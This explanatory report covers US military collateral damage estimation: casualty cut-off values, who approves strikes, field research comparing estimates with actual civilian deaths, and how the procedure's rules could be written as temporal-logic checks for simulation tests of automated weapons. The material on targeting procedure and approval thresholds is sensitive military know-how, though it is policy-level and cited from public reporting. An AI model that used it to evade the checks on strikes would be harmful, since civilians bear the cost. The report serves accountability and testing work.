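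The analyst can also restrict the timing of an attack around events. If a weekly gathering fills a nearby hall, the analyst can rule out an attack during it. If the usual casualty estimates are too high both day and night, but a festival draws people away from the area, the analyst can allow the attack only while the festival is on.

### Who approves

If every estimate exceeds the cut-off value, the call is "5 High". Under the 2015 rules, such a strike needed the approval of the Secretary of Defense or the President, unless they had delegated that authority to a commander. The same two officials could set the cut-off value. If they gave no guidance, the combatant commander for the region could set one in the rules of engagement. A higher headquarters could also add stricter measures that turned a low call into a high one.

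The military refers sensitive targets to the highest approval authorities through the Sensitive Target Approval and Review process. A target is sensitive if the expected harm to civilians, the political consequences or other serious effects exceed limits set for the operation. Every 5 High target is sensitive, but a target can be sensitive even if no casualties are expected. For example, a target near an international border can be sensitive if the planner cannot keep the strike's effects from crossing the border. A strike near a chemical plant may also go to review despite a low collateral damage estimate, because of the harm a stray bomb could cause. A program that predicted the approval level from the casualty estimate alone would get such cases wrong.

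Below that level, the rules of engagement set out who may approve a strike, depending on the call and the type of target. In Afghanistan in 2009, according to the Joint Staff, the unit that wanted a strike contacted a targeting cell, which made the estimate with help from intelligence agencies if necessary. Staff then briefed a commander, who approved or rejected the attack. American rules of engagement applied to American aircraft and other rules to allied ones, so the choice of aircraft could change who had to approve dropping the same bomb on the same building.

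### Estimates under time pressure

Aircrew and observers shorten this process by making quick estimates in the field. The combatant commander decides who may make them. The Joint Chiefs of Staff want those people to use the same concepts and radius tables as the analysts, and to record their judgment so that others can review it later.

Field estimates are stricter in one respect, because they normally stop short of Level 4. When the house stood 60 metres from the weapons store, a formal estimate reached a low call at Level 4. A field estimate would have stopped at Level 3 with a high call, because even the shorter radius there was 90 metres. Field estimates carry added risk because their inputs are less reliable. Someone in a cockpit or under fire has little time to check, and may not see the house or may mistake a school for a warehouse.

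The method also does not limit the right of self-defence. A commander whose troops are under fire does not have to wait for a low call, but should use no more force than a decisive response requires.

### Where the cut-off value came from

Before 2001, commanders judged proportionality without a number. In 2021, Defense Daily traced how that changed, largely through the recollections of Peter Gersten, a retired Air Force colonel. Gersten led a cell that operated Predator drones in 2001 and later served as a deputy commander in the campaign against the Islamic State.

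On 7 October 2001, the first day of the war in Afghanistan, an armed Predator found the Taliban leader Mullah Omar getting into a car in Kandahar. Gersten's team believed the four people close by were bodyguards, but a military lawyer in Florida objected that they might be civilians, and Omar drove away. Some months later, Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, held a conference to agree on limits in advance. An officer with a limit of six who saw four bystanders could then attack without another argument. On this account, the cut-off value began as a way to protect commanders' freedom to strike, although its defenders now value it mainly for protecting civilians.

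The limit was 30 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. During much of the Obama administration it was zero for most targets, until the government relaxed the rules at the end of 2016. It also varied by target, and Gersten said it was 30 for Osama bin Laden and typically zero for a low-level commander. This sliding scale takes military advantage into account, because a commander may accept more casualties without higher approval when the target is more important.

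An officer who expected a strike to exceed the casualty limit could ask a superior for permission. Gersten described waking General Lloyd Austin, then head of Central Command, to request authority for 15 casualties, and said that Austin left the decision to Gersten "100 times out of 100". This is one officer's memory of events several years earlier. If it is accurate, officers in that campaign had to call for approval to exceed the limit, but the limit rarely prevented a strike.

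### The same strike in different theatres

The weapons store example shows how much depends on the cut-off value. The casualty estimates stay at 2 by day and 3 by night, and only the cut-off changes. Defense Daily reported the cut-offs of 0 and 30 from real campaigns.

| Cut-off value | Day estimate: 2 | Night estimate: 3 | Call |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Above | Above | 5 High |
| 2 | Within | Above | 5 Low, day attack only |
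| 30 | Within | Within | 5 Low, at any hour |

The bomb, the house and the expected harm are the same in every row. In the first row, the Secretary of Defense or the President decides, unless they have delegated the decision. In the last row, a local commander may be able to approve the attack at once.

If the limit is zero, an estimate of even 0.1 casualties exceeds it, because the analyst rounds up to 1. A single building at the edge of the hazard area is therefore enough for a high call, unless something shields it or surveillance shows that it is empty.

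The density table also affects the rating. Suppose another command has the same cut-off value of 2 but a daytime density of 4 for this kind of house, perhaps because more people there work at home. The daytime estimate becomes 2.4, which rounds up to 3. The daytime and nighttime estimates now both exceed the limit, so a strike rated "day attack only" in the first region is rated 5 High in the second. This change is reasonable because the number of people in danger differs, whereas a change in the cut-off value reflects only a decision about how much harm to accept.

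Tolerance for civilian casualties can differ even more between countries. Lattimer (2023), in *Assessing Israel’s Approach to Proportionality in the Conduct of Hostilities in Gaza*, inferred from a strike on Jabalia that Israel's tolerance was several times that of the United States in the war against the Islamic State.

### Arguments for and against a number

Supporters of a casualty cut-off value say it makes commanders think about civilians before the bombing starts. Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch told Defense Daily that without one, or something like it, nothing forces a discussion of how much harm is acceptable in a given theatre. Chris Woods, the director of Airwars, a group that investigates civilian harm, argued that air forces especially need such a check because they are so far removed from the people below. He also said that civilians fare better when the limits are lower.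 That is plausible but hard to test, because the limits loosened at the end of 2016 as the fighting moved into the large city of Mosul, where civilian deaths would probably have risen under any rule.

Gersten objected that a number fixed in advance cannot allow for the confusion and speed of combat, which commanders train to handle. David Deptula, a retired general, objected specifically to a limit of zero. The law of war permits an attack that will certainly kill civilians if their deaths are not excessive, and Deptula argued that a stricter standard prolongs the war and gives the enemy more time to commit atrocities. A more senior official can still approve a strike above the limit, but if the request takes hours, the target may drive away before the answer comes.

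Marc Garlasco, a former Pentagon targeting analyst who now advises the Dutch civilian-protection group PAX, made a different criticism. He argued that the limit served little purpose because nobody checked the estimates against the deaths that followed. This is a serious objection to the estimates, but it would apply to any other rule that relied on them.

Some journalists and human rights organisations called the cut-off value a war crime. Graham (2018), in *The Non-combatant Casualty Cut-off Value*, rejected this charge because of the state of mind that the Rome Statute, the treaty that established the International Criminal Court, requires for a conviction. The charge also mistakes a limit on who could approve a strike under the American procedure for a permit to kill that many people. The commander still had to judge whether the expected harm was excessive. That judgement depends on the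 importance of the target, so no single cut-off value can separate lawful strikes from unlawful ones. A strike expected to injure one civilian can be unlawful if the target is trivial, and one expected to injure 20 can be lawful if the target is important enough.

### Removal, and the position in 2025 and 2026

The Pentagon stopped using cut-off values in 2018. A spokesman told Defense Daily that the department "did not find them to be either effective or useful". The department listed their removal among the lessons of the war against the Islamic State that went into edition C of the instruction. The 2015 text defines 5 High as an estimate above the cut-off value, so later editions presumably define it differently.

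Individual operations could still have a numerical limit after joint doctrine dropped the number. Each operation's limit had always come from its rules of engagement, where a President, Secretary or combatant commander could still set one. In 2021 it was still undecided whether a planned policy on civilian harm would restore the cut-off value or adopt an alternative without numbers. The department issued that policy in December 2023. Its requirements included a standard way for commands to assess reports of civilian harm.

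Since then the approval rules have loosened, although the details are mostly secret. In March 2026 ProPublica, citing more than a dozen current and former national security personnel, reported that President Trump and his aides had lowered the level of authorisation needed for lethal force and widened the categories of targets. The Pentagon had also cut about 90 percent of its civilian-protection programme, according to former staff. ProPublica did not report whether a numerical limit was in force. That same month Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth promised "No stupid rules of engagement" for the war with Iran, according to Breaking Defense's *In memo to CENTCOM commanders Cooper warns of duty to protect civilians* (2026). Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, wrote the memo mentioned in the title.

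Casualty figures cannot show which limits applied to a strike. The Pentagon's *Annual Report on Civilian Casualties in Connection with United States Military Operations* (2026) counts 80 civilians killed and 171 injured in one attack on the Yemeni port of Ras Isa in April 2025. Planners may have expected far fewer casualties, or someone with the authority to approve a high estimate may have done so.

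The reaction to civilian deaths since the cuts could lead the Pentagon to restore part of the civilian-protection programme, according to *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (Rose and Allam, August 2026).

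## How well have the estimates matched what strikes did?

As of early 2021, the American military had never systematically compared its casualty estimates with actual casualties. Most of the public evidence on the estimates' accuracy comes from journalists who visited bombed sites in Iraq and Syria, and from military records that one of them sued to obtain. This evidence suggests that the estimates failed mostly because planners did not know who or what was at the target, and only occasionally because a bomb missed.

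An estimate can be wrong for four reasons. The target may not be what the analyst thinks it is. There may be civilians nobody has seen. The weapon, or something it sets off, may do harm beyond the radius listed in the tables. The analyst may have the wrong figure for how many people are in a building. *The overlooked importance of intelligence analysis in IHL* (IHL is international humanitarian law, or the law of war) separates the first three from harm that a commander foresaw and accepted as proportionate.

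The procedure models these errors unevenly, and only the number of people in a building has its own table. It assumes that the target has been correctly identified and leaves out passers-by nobody could have predicted. The radius allows for ordinary aiming and location errors, but according to the Joint Chiefs of Staff the method assumes that the weapon works as designed. It leaves out malfunctions and secondary explosions, in which munitions or fuel at the target blow up. The tables also assume rolling ground and soft soil, and a weapon's effects can reach significantly farther on flat open ground.

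The casualty worksheet can also miss civilians inside the target. It covers the surrounding buildings, but it includes the target only if the analyst has classed it as dual-use. If planners wrongly believe that only the enemy uses a house, the estimate leaves out the family inside.

### Checking a strike afterwards

After a strike, the military checks for civilian harm in what it calls a collateral damage assessment. The rules for these assessments are in a separate instruction, CJCSI 3162.02A, and a 2024 interim notice. Records from the war against the Islamic State give the clearest public picture of how such checks worked in practice. The journalist Azmat Khan obtained the records through information requests and a lawsuit, and analysed them for The New York Times in December 2021.

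The military began a check when a unit noticed possible civilian casualties in its own footage, or when an outside group or news outlet reported them. Most of the checks Khan obtained followed reports from Airwars, according to *“Mistakes” in War* (2024), a law article Khan co-wrote. The military rated a report "credible" if the strike had more likely than not caused civilian casualties.

In 1,311 assessments, military investigators visited the site of a strike only once and interviewed witnesses or survivors only twice. A military spokesman told the Times that investigators might be unable to reach sites in hostile territory. They relied mostly on aerial video, which was often too short to show anyone carrying survivors out of the rubble. In January 2017, a preplanned strike in the Zerai neighbourhood of Mosul was expected to cause no civilian casualties but killed 16 civilians. Investigators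 dismissed the report after watching 82 seconds of footage, and the Pentagon acknowledged the deaths only in September 2020.

The findings did little to improve later estimates. Only a quarter of the records included any further review, recommendations or lessons, and the forms had no boxes for the causes of an error, which made it hard to look for patterns. The Pentagon told Defense Daily that it routinely updates the method with analysis of weapons and strikes. The updates it has described publicly, such as tests with buried munitions, mostly concern how weapons behave, so they would not correct a mistaken belief that a house is empty.

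### One strike in five

In *The Uncounted*, Khan and Gopal (2017) report what they describe as the first systematic on-the-ground survey of air strikes in the war against the Islamic State. Over 18 months, they visited the sites of nearly 150 strikes in northern Iraq, soon after the group lost the territory. They interviewed hundreds of witnesses, survivors and officials, photographed bomb fragments and studied satellite images.

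For their main result, they tried to include every strike in three areas, not only those that had drawn complaints. Khan explained in PBS's *Report finds disparities in civilian deaths from U.S.-led ISIS bombing campaign* that the areas were the centre of Qaiyara, the town of Shura and the Aden district of East Mosul. They found 103 strikes and gave the coordinates and date ranges to the American-led coalition's analysts, who checked them against the coalition's logs.

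One in five of the strikes checked on the ground had killed a civilian. That rate changed little when the rule for matching a site to a logged strike was made stricter or looser. With a limit of 600 metres, 15 of the 65 strikes had killed a total of at least 54 people, according to an extract in Transform Defence's *The human tragedies of 'precision' bombings* (2018). The coalition's data listed civilian deaths in 89 of more than 14,000 strikes in Iraq, or about one in 157, so the rate found on the ground was 31 times the official one.

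Some of the gap between the two rates may arise because Khan and Gopal surveyed places where people lived, whereas the coalition's figure covers the whole country, including strikes on empty desert. But that difference doesn't easily explain so large a gap, and in many cases the coalition had no record of deaths that witnesses could describe in detail.

The survey also did not compare deaths with the estimates made before each strike, so a strike that killed two people may have been expected to kill two. But the cut-off value was zero for most targets until the end of 2016, so for much of this period a strike with any expected casualties should have needed special approval. Either commanders approved many more such strikes than the public record suggests, or many estimates of zero were wrong. The individual cases suggest that the estimates were wrong.

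### Causes in the military's own records

Khan obtained 1,311 assessments, fewer than half of the at least 2,866 that the military wrote on strikes in Iraq and Syria between September 2014 and January 2018. Of the 1,311, the military had rated 216 credible. The Times visited the sites of 60 of these credible cases and about three dozen other sites. At 35 of the credible sites, it could find both the exact point of impact and people who had been there. Khan then sorted the cases by cause.

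| Cause | Cases the military rated credible | Sites the Times visited |
|---|---|---|
| Civilians mistaken for the enemy | 4% of cases | 17% of incidents, nearly a third of casualties |
| Civilians present but not detected | A fifth of cases, slightly less of casualties | 37% of credible cases, nearly three-quarters of casualties |
| People who entered after the weapon was fired | Over half of cases, 10% of casualties | No figure |
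| Secondary explosions | Nearly a third of casualties | Half of casualties |

The shares in the last column add up to more than 100 percent because one strike can have several causes. The sites are not a random sample, because Khan needed survivors who could talk and a location precise enough to find. *“Mistakes” in War* adds that the military's records probably understate the number of mistakes, because they leave out strikes that investigators wrongly dismissed.

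The figures also don't measure the worksheet's accuracy alone, because most strikes in the campaign were "dynamic", meaning that forces found and attacked the target within minutes or hours. Officers often replaced the full estimate for these strikes with a quick judgement from a video feed. *Benchmarks for Reducing Civilian Harm in Armed Conflict* (Marguiles, 2023) reports that some units invoked self-defence too readily and so avoided the rules for planned attacks. It also cites a finding by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, that training in avoiding civilian harm was "negligible" in many parts of the American military. Civilian harm therefore resulted both from not using the procedure and from using it on false information.

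### The wrong target

According to the instruction's 2015 footnote, most collateral damage incidents came from misidentified targets. The Times figures are much lower, at 4 percent of cases in the records and 17 percent at the sites visited. One reason is that investigators who look only from the air often cannot tell that a strike hit the wrong people. Larry Lewis, a former Pentagon and State Department adviser, and a colleague made this point in a dissenting footnote to a 2018 study for the Joint Chiefs. They called misidentification one of the two leading causes of civilian casualties in American operations and expected reports to undercount it where there were few troops on the ground.

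Another reason is that the first two rows of the table overlap in practice. In July 2016 American special forces bombed what they believed were three enemy staging areas near the Syrian hamlet of Tokhar, and reported killing 85 fighters. The military later accepted that between 7 and 24 civilians mixed in with the fighters might have died. Villagers told the Times that there had been no fighters near the houses, and the newspaper documented more than 120 civilian deaths. The Times classified Tokhar as a failure to detect civilians, but if the villagers are right, the military also misidentified the target. The evidence supports calling misidentification a leading cause, but whether it is the largest depends on how one classifies cases like this.

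Misidentification often began with ordinary behaviour. In September 2015 the coalition bombed two family homes in Mosul and killed four people, including the wife and daughter of Basim Razzo, a businessman who survived. The coalition posted a video of the strike that described the houses as a car-bomb factory. According to the military's later review, quoted in *“Mistakes” in War*, the evidence was that up to seven men had stood outside and some had opened and closed a gate for cars. Nobody had seen a weapon, but the analysts discounted this because they reasoned that the Islamic State hid its weapons.

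Confirmation bias, the habit of reading new evidence as support for what one already believes, can lead to errors in identifying targets. In November 2016 a task force looking for an explosives factory in Syria saw white bags in a walled compound and took them for ammonium nitrate, an ingredient of home-made bombs. It hit a truck from the compound and thought it saw a secondary explosion, which would suggest that the truck carried explosives. On that basis it won approval to bomb three buildings. The military's review found no ammonium nitrate and no secondary explosion. A wall had reflected the first blast and made it look like a second one. The review concluded that the place was more likely a cotton gin.

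Watching a target for longer did not always prevent misidentification. According to declassified files that Airwars published, the coalition observed a building in Raqqa for six hours in December 2016, then killed at least seven civilians after wrongly judging that they were carrying weapons and wearing tactical vests. At the sites the Times visited, misidentification was as common in strikes planned long in advance as in hurried ones.

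The most serious recent case may belong here too. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, a strike killed about 120 children at a school in the Iranian town of Minab. According to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026), press reports citing American officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir, whose Maven software helped the military select targets in that war, says there is no evidence that its product was at fault. If planners had old information about what the building was for, a correct radius would not have protected the school, because they would have drawn it around the wrong place. That is the most likely explanation, but it is not established, because the Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

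### People nobody saw

Analysts sometimes concluded from a short look at the video feed, called a "collateral scan", that an area was free of civilians. One of these scans lasted 11 seconds. Drones were scarce during the battles for Mosul and Raqqa. Even good video did not show people indoors, under trees or beneath the tarpaulins that shaded market stalls.

Analysts also misjudged how people behave in a war. Some records contain the belief that residents leave their homes when they hear aircraft. Residents told the Times that they instead crowded together in one house for safety. Around Tokhar, about 200 villagers had been sleeping in four houses every night for a month.

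This also affects the population tables. At the invented night-time density in the weapons store example, four such houses would hold 48 people, about a quarter of the number sheltering at Tokhar. A table based on "standard maximum" densities is cautious in normal times, but its figures can be far too low once people have fled their homes. No published study measures how often this happens, so the error in the population figures is the least documented of the four.

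Restricting the time of an attack did not always prevent civilian harm either. In February 2017 the military took a hospital in Mosul off the no-strike list because it believed only the Islamic State still used the building. Analysts had seen images of children there the week before, but decided a night attack would address the risk to them. The strike killed four civilians and injured six.

In more than half of the credible cases, someone entered the area between the weapon's release and its impact. Most of these strikes killed one or two people, so they account for only a tenth of acknowledged casualties. Some of these casualties were hard to avoid. In Mosul in March 2017, a crew twice called off an attack because civilians had come into view, then killed a man pushing a cart on the third attempt. Reviewers of another strike noted that an extra aircraft with a wider view might have helped.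 CNA, a research organisation that advises the military, has proposed software that would warn operators when people move into the area or the scene has changed since the analyst made the estimate.

### Explosions beyond the radius

Khan reported that American precision bombs almost always hit their targets, which suggests that the tables' allowance for aiming error is sound. In one of the exceptions, in January 2017, a bomb malfunctioned and only partly collapsed a building in East Mosul, and the crew struck again while eight civilians were still inside. But the large losses came from explosives at the target.

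The clearest example is the bombing of a car-bomb factory in Hawija, north of Baghdad, in June 2015. Apartment houses surrounded the industrial district, but planners recorded a shed as the nearest collateral concern. They did not know that dozens of displaced families were living in abandoned houses within the district. The Netherlands, whose aircraft were to drop the bombs, accepted only strikes with no expected civilian casualties. Planners therefore revised the choice of munitions until their model estimated zero. The factory's contents then exploded with a shock wave visible more than 750 feet (about 230 metres) from the target. A military investigation found that as many as 70 civilians had died.

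Hawija shows a weakness in any numerical limit. The planners kept adjusting the attack until the estimate met the limit, as the procedure requires. Such adjustments reduce the harm included in the model but may not reduce the harm it leaves out. At Hawija, the model left out secondary explosions, although the target was a bomb factory. The Times judged that planners could have predicted the secondary explosions in at least half of the visited strikes that had them.

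In the other half, it is possible that nobody knew about the explosives. On 17 March 2017 an American aircraft dropped one guided bomb on two snipers in the al-Jadida neighbourhood of West Mosul. The bomb had a delay fuze, but it set off explosives that the Islamic State had planted, and more than 100 civilians sheltering in the building died.

According to documents described by Defense Daily, the estimate failed partly because bad weather had stopped video surveillance for two days. The targeting staff did not make even an informal estimate just before the strike because the snipers were threatening Iraqi troops within 65 metres of the building. An earlier study of residents' habits had suggested that civilians were unlikely to be there. The investigating officer wrote that the commander would not have approved the attack if he had known how many people were inside. John Emery, a scholar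 who has written about such estimates, called the strike negligent because heavy civilian casualties were foreseeable in a crowded city.

### Correcting the estimates in both directions

The Joint Civilian Casualty Study, which Sarah Sewall and Larry Lewis wrote for the Joint Staff in 2010, called for the military to check its estimation tools against real-world data. Lewis and a co-author repeated the proposal in 2018 in Just Security's *Civilian Casualties*, saying that the method had never been calibrated this way. They suggested a study of how well estimates matched results, which might find situations where analysts expect too few casualties and others where they expect too many. Correcting the underestimates would protect civilians, and correcting the overestimates would let commanders carry out attacks that they now avoid unnecessarily.

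The basic calculation is simple. If $e_i$ is the estimate for strike $i$ and $c_i$ is the number of casualties that followed, then over many strikes

$$r = \frac{\sum c_i}{\sum e_i}.$$

If $r$ is 1, the estimates are right on average. A single strike is weak evidence of accuracy, since an estimate of 3 people harmed may be sound even if the strike harms nobody or harms 12. The procedure is meant to be cautious, so $r$ should be below 1. If $r$ were 0.5 for one kind of target and 2 for another, analysts would know to lower their estimates for the first and raise them for the second.

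The military already has some of the data, because its assessment files usually contain the pre-strike estimate. But the files exist only for strikes that somebody reported, so they leave out most cases in which an estimate was too high. The official casualty counts are also unreliable. Where no journalist or outside group had investigated on the ground first, the Times found nearly twice as many civilian casualties as the military had acknowledged. If an analyst expects two casualties and a strike causes four, but investigators find only two, the estimate looks correct. Lewis and a co-author warned that poor counts after one strike lead to poor estimates before the next.

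Estimates of zero, like those for Hawija and Zerai, are a further problem because multiplying them by a correction factor of 2, or even 20, still gives zero. To correct such cases, analysts would have to add an allowance for unseen people, based on how often apparently empty buildings turn out to be occupied.

In January 2021 Lewis told Defense Daily that this recommendation and many others had led to very little, because the Pentagon had put nobody in charge of the work and set aside no money for it.

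### The defenders' case

The procedure's defenders say its critics look only at strikes that went wrong. Just Security's *Avoiding Collateral Damage on the Battlefield*, a 2021 article by people who have served in military operations, argues that this distorts the scale of the problem because strikes that spare nearby civilians go unreported. The article says the method incorporates lessons from earlier operations, and notes that Human Rights Watch has called the method the military's best means of minimising civilian casualties. It adds that enemies who hide among civilians or use them as shields make accurate estimates harder.

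The criticism applies to the Times records, which are by design a collection of suspected failures. It applies much less to the work of Khan and Gopal, who tried to count every strike in their three areas. Defenders can also cite their result, since Khan and Gopal found no civilian deaths from four out of five strikes.

Whether the procedure reduced harm is harder to establish. The Field Artillery Association's *The Emergence of Armed Drones and Today's Collateral Damage Problem* argues that armed drones have dramatically reduced civilian casualties, and credits the estimation method with success as well. But better sensors, smaller warheads and the procedure arrived together, so their effects are hard to separate. The procedure plausibly helped, because moving an aimpoint or setting a bomb to explode underground reduces the danger to neighboring houses. Lewis, however, argued in the Times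 that the military used its precision to attack in places where it would previously have held back, not to make each attack safer. If so, the procedure could reduce the harm from each strike while the total stayed the same or rose.

The defenders also warn that most of these practices come from counter-insurgency campaigns, in which American aircraft could watch a target at length, and that many would be unworkable against an enemy of similar strength. The same procedure may therefore perform worse in a larger war than it did in Iraq and Syria.

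### How much a rule could have caught

The Times figures give a rough upper limit on the harm that the rules about radii and casualty estimates could have prevented if planners had applied them perfectly to what they believed at the time. Among the casualties the military acknowledged, secondary explosions account for nearly a third, undetected civilians for slightly less than a fifth and people who entered late for a tenth. Applying the rules to the planners' information would have prevented almost none of these casualties. The three categories make up about 60 percent of the total if they do not overlap, and about a third if they overlap completely. That leaves a rough upper limit of between 40 percent and two-thirds, which still includes casualties from wrong targets and bombs that missed.

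At the sites the Times visited, undetected civilians alone account for nearly three-quarters of casualties, so the upper limit there is little more than a quarter. This lower figure is probably closer to the truth because it includes people the cameras missed. But it comes from a few dozen sites, and the deadliest strikes have a large effect on it.

The limit would be higher if the rules were applied to the facts instead of the planners' beliefs. Anyone who had known about the villagers at Tokhar would have had to treat the four houses as dual-use at best, and the case would have gone to Level 5 with a high casualty estimate. No analyst in an operations centre has that knowledge, but someone testing a weapon in simulation does, because the tester decides where every civilian is.

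## Can the procedure's rules be written as failure conditions?

Testers can write most of the procedure's rules as failure conditions. A computer can check the record of a simulated run against the distance rule, the casualty worksheet and the required order of identification, approval and firing. Some of these checks need numbers that are secret or that vary by operation. A few rules, especially the one against excessive harm, depend on human judgment, so the tester has to make that judgment for each scenario.

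### Traffic law as a precedent

Engineers who work on automated cars have already turned rules written for people into formulas. In *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability*, Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll (2020) write that traffic rules are "fuzzy and not well defined", so nobody can verify in a simulation that a car obeys them. They wrote the legal rules for dual carriageways in linear temporal logic and evaluated the formal rules on a public dataset. *Extending Urban Multi-Lane Spatial Logic to Formalise Road Junction Rules* (2021) lists similar efforts, including one that put three German overtaking rules into the same notation. It also mentions ranking rules by priority to handle exceptions and conflicts between rules.

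The closest precedent for a weapons test is *FixDrive* (2025). It takes formal versions of Chinese and Singaporean traffic laws from an earlier project, LawBreaker, and uses them to determine automatically whether a simulated drive broke the law. Because the laws are in a form that a computer can check, the software can also repair the car's driving behaviour, at a reported cost of eight US cents per violation. Traffic law is an easier case than CDE, however, because its speed limits are public.

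### Signal temporal logic

LawBreaker's language builds on signal temporal logic (STL), which also suits CDE. A signal is any quantity the simulator records throughout a run, such as a vehicle's speed or the distance from a target to the nearest house. An STL formula states what must be true of the signals, and when. *ScenicRules* (2026), a benchmark for automated driving, uses only two of the logic's time operators, "always" (written G, for "globally") and "eventually" (written F). A simple formula in *FixDrive* is "always speed < 60".

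Every formula has a margin. For a comparison such as "x is greater than c", *Time-Staging Enhancement of Hybrid System Falsification* (2018) defines the margin as x − c. Longer formulas combine the margins of their parts. "And" takes the smallest, "or" takes the largest, and "not" reverses the sign. "Always" takes the smallest margin over the whole run, and "eventually" takes the largest. Suppose the rule is that a car's speed always stays below 60. A car that drives at 50, then 57, then 52 has margins of 10, 3 and 8, so the margin for the run is 3. If the car reaches a top speed of 61, the margin is −1.

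A yes-or-no check would give the same answer for a car that peaked at 57 and one that peaked at 30. The margin shows which run came closer to a violation, so a search can move in that direction, as *Multi-Armed Bandits for Boolean Connectives in Hybrid System Falsification (Extended Version)* (2019) explains. A second problem with yes-or-no rules, according to *Predictive Traffic Rule Compliance using Reinforcement Learning* (2025), is that they do not account for reasonable deviations, such as speeding briefly to avoid an obstacle.

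*Quantitative Monitoring of Signal First-Order Logic* (2026) proves, for a related logic, that a run with a positive margin satisfies the formula and a run with a negative margin violates it. A run with a margin of exactly zero could do either. CDE treats an object exactly on the boundary as outside the hazard area, so the tester has to count zero as a pass.

### The core requirement

The central rule of CDE fits into one formula. The version here is an analytical construction from the 2015 text, not an official statement of the rule:

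$$\mathbf{G}\,\Bigl[\,E \rightarrow P \wedge \bigl(\min_i (d_i - R_i) \ge 0 \;\vee\; C \le N \;\vee\; A\bigr)\Bigr]$$

The weapon may engage a target only if the target is positively identified and at least one of three other conditions holds: every collateral object is at least the applicable radius away, the casualty estimate is within the cut-off value, or the required authority has approved the strike.

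| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| $\mathbf{G}$ | Always: at every moment of the run |
| $E$ | The weapon engages a target at that moment, by firing or releasing a munition |
| $\rightarrow$ | If the left side is true, the right side must also be true |
| $P$ | Positive identification of the target holds |
| $\wedge$, $\vee$ | And, or |
| $d_i$ | Distance from the aimpoint, target outline or impact zone to collateral object $i$ |
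| $R_i$ | Collateral effects radius for object $i$, given the weapon, the fuze and the kind of object |
| $\min_i$ | The smallest value among all collateral objects |
| $C$ | Casualty estimate from Level 5 |
| $N$ | Casualty cut-off value |
| $A$ | The authority that must approve a high call has approved this strike |

The formula uses the values of $P$ and $A$ at the moment of engagement, so an identification that has lapsed does not count, and neither does an approval that arrives ten seconds after release. The Joint Chiefs of Staff want forces to identify a target while they develop it and again just before they attack.

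As it stands, the formula is too lenient towards dual-use targets. A power station with no houses nearby meets the distance condition but still needs a casualty estimate, as does a target that could itself release a toxic plume. The formula is too strict about self-defence, which the procedure does not limit. If $D$ marks a target that is dual-use or hazardous in itself, and $S$ marks a genuine case of self-defence, a fuller version is

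$$\mathbf{G}\,\Bigl[\,E \rightarrow P \wedge \bigl((\min_i (d_i - R_i) \ge 0 \wedge \neg D) \;\vee\; C \le N \;\vee\; A \;\vee\; S\bigr)\Bigr],$$

where $\neg$ means "not". The author of the scenario should decide when $S$ is true. A weapon that could declare its own self-defence could excuse any strike.

Low calls also need approval under the rules of engagement. A tester can cover this by numbering the levels of command and requiring the approver's number to be at least as high as the one the call requires. Under the 2015 text, a strike with a high call may use only the weapon and method that the analyst assessed, so $A$ should become false if the weapon switches to a different warhead after approval.

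A weapon that never fires satisfies both versions of the formula, because $E$ is never true. Testers therefore also need to require that the weapon does its job. For scenarios with an isolated and clearly lawful target, this requirement could be $\mathbf{F}_{[0,T]}\,K$, meaning the weapon destroys the target ($K$) within the allowed time $T$. CDE has a similar condition in its third basic question, where a safer method of attack is acceptable only if it still accomplishes the mission.

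### A margin in metres

For a single collateral object, the margin of the distance condition is the object's distance from the aimpoint minus the radius. In the weapons store example, the house stands 60 metres from the aimpoint and the invented Level 4 radius is 40 metres, so the margin is 20 metres. The house could be up to 20 metres closer without changing the call.

If there are several objects, the score for the distance condition is the smallest margin, which may not belong to the nearest object. The open-air market is 80 metres from the aimpoint and has a margin of −10 metres, because the 90-metre Level 3 radius applies to people outdoors. The house is only 60 metres away but has a margin of +20 metres. The distance condition therefore scores −10, and the strike can go ahead only if the casualty estimate is within the cut-off or the right person approves the strike.

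The tester should look up the radius for what the simulated weapon actually does. If the low call required a delay fuze but the weapon selects a surface burst, the applicable radius is 200 metres, and the margin for the house falls to 60 − 200 = −140 metres. The formula therefore enforces the restrictions that come with a low call.

For a moving target, the distance that counts is the one at detonation. Suppose the truck from the earlier example is 450 metres from a village at release and drives 300 metres towards it while the bomb falls. With the 200-metre radius for a surface burst, the margin is +250 metres at release but −50 metres at detonation. The formula for this case has two moments in it:

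$$\mathbf{G}\,\bigl[\,\text{release} \rightarrow \mathbf{G}_{[0,T]}\,(\text{detonation} \rightarrow \min_i (d_i - R_i) \ge 0)\bigr],$$

where $T$ is now the longest possible flight time. This check is stricter than the procedure, which asks only for "reasonable confidence" at release. If the truck was driving away from the village and unexpectedly turned around, a human crew could have complied with the rule and still have hit the truck beside a house. A tester can allow for this by repeating the run with different driver behaviour and choosing a minimum share of repeats that must pass.

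The casualty condition also has a margin, the cut-off minus the estimate, measured in people. With the house 25 metres from the aimpoint and a cut-off of 2, the night estimate of 3 gives a margin of −1. The daytime estimate is 1.2 before rounding and 2 after it. Testers can safely use the unrounded figure because the cut-off is a whole number, so rounding up never moves an estimate from within the cut-off to above it. The daytime margin is then 0.8 instead of 0, which gives a search more information. The casualty factor still jumps, however, so moving the house from 25 to 19 metres lowers the night margin from −1 to −10.

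### Counting the aiming error twice

In a simulated strike on a fixed target, a tester who measures the distance from where the bomb lands to the nearest house counts the aiming error twice, because the collateral effects radius already includes an allowance for it.

The earlier warhead has a harmful distance of 30 metres and a total error of 10 metres, which add up to a radius of 40 metres. A house stands 45 metres from the aimpoint, so the margin is +5 metres and the call is low. In the simulation, the bomb lands 8 metres off towards the house, 37 metres from it. If the tester subtracts the full radius from that distance, the margin is −3 metres and the run fails, even though the bomb landed within the expected error and its harmful effects stopped 7 metres short of the house. The run fails because the tester counted error twice, once in the measured distance and again in the radius.

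The tester can measure consistently in two ways. To check whether the weapon followed the procedure, the tester measures from the planned aimpoint and subtracts the full radius. To check whether the explosion could have hurt anyone, the tester measures from the simulated point of impact and subtracts only the harmful distance, here 30 metres. Because the radius also allows for target location error, the first check has to start from the target's recorded coordinates, even though the simulator has the true ones. For a moving target, the first check starts from the target's position at detonation, not from the point of impact.

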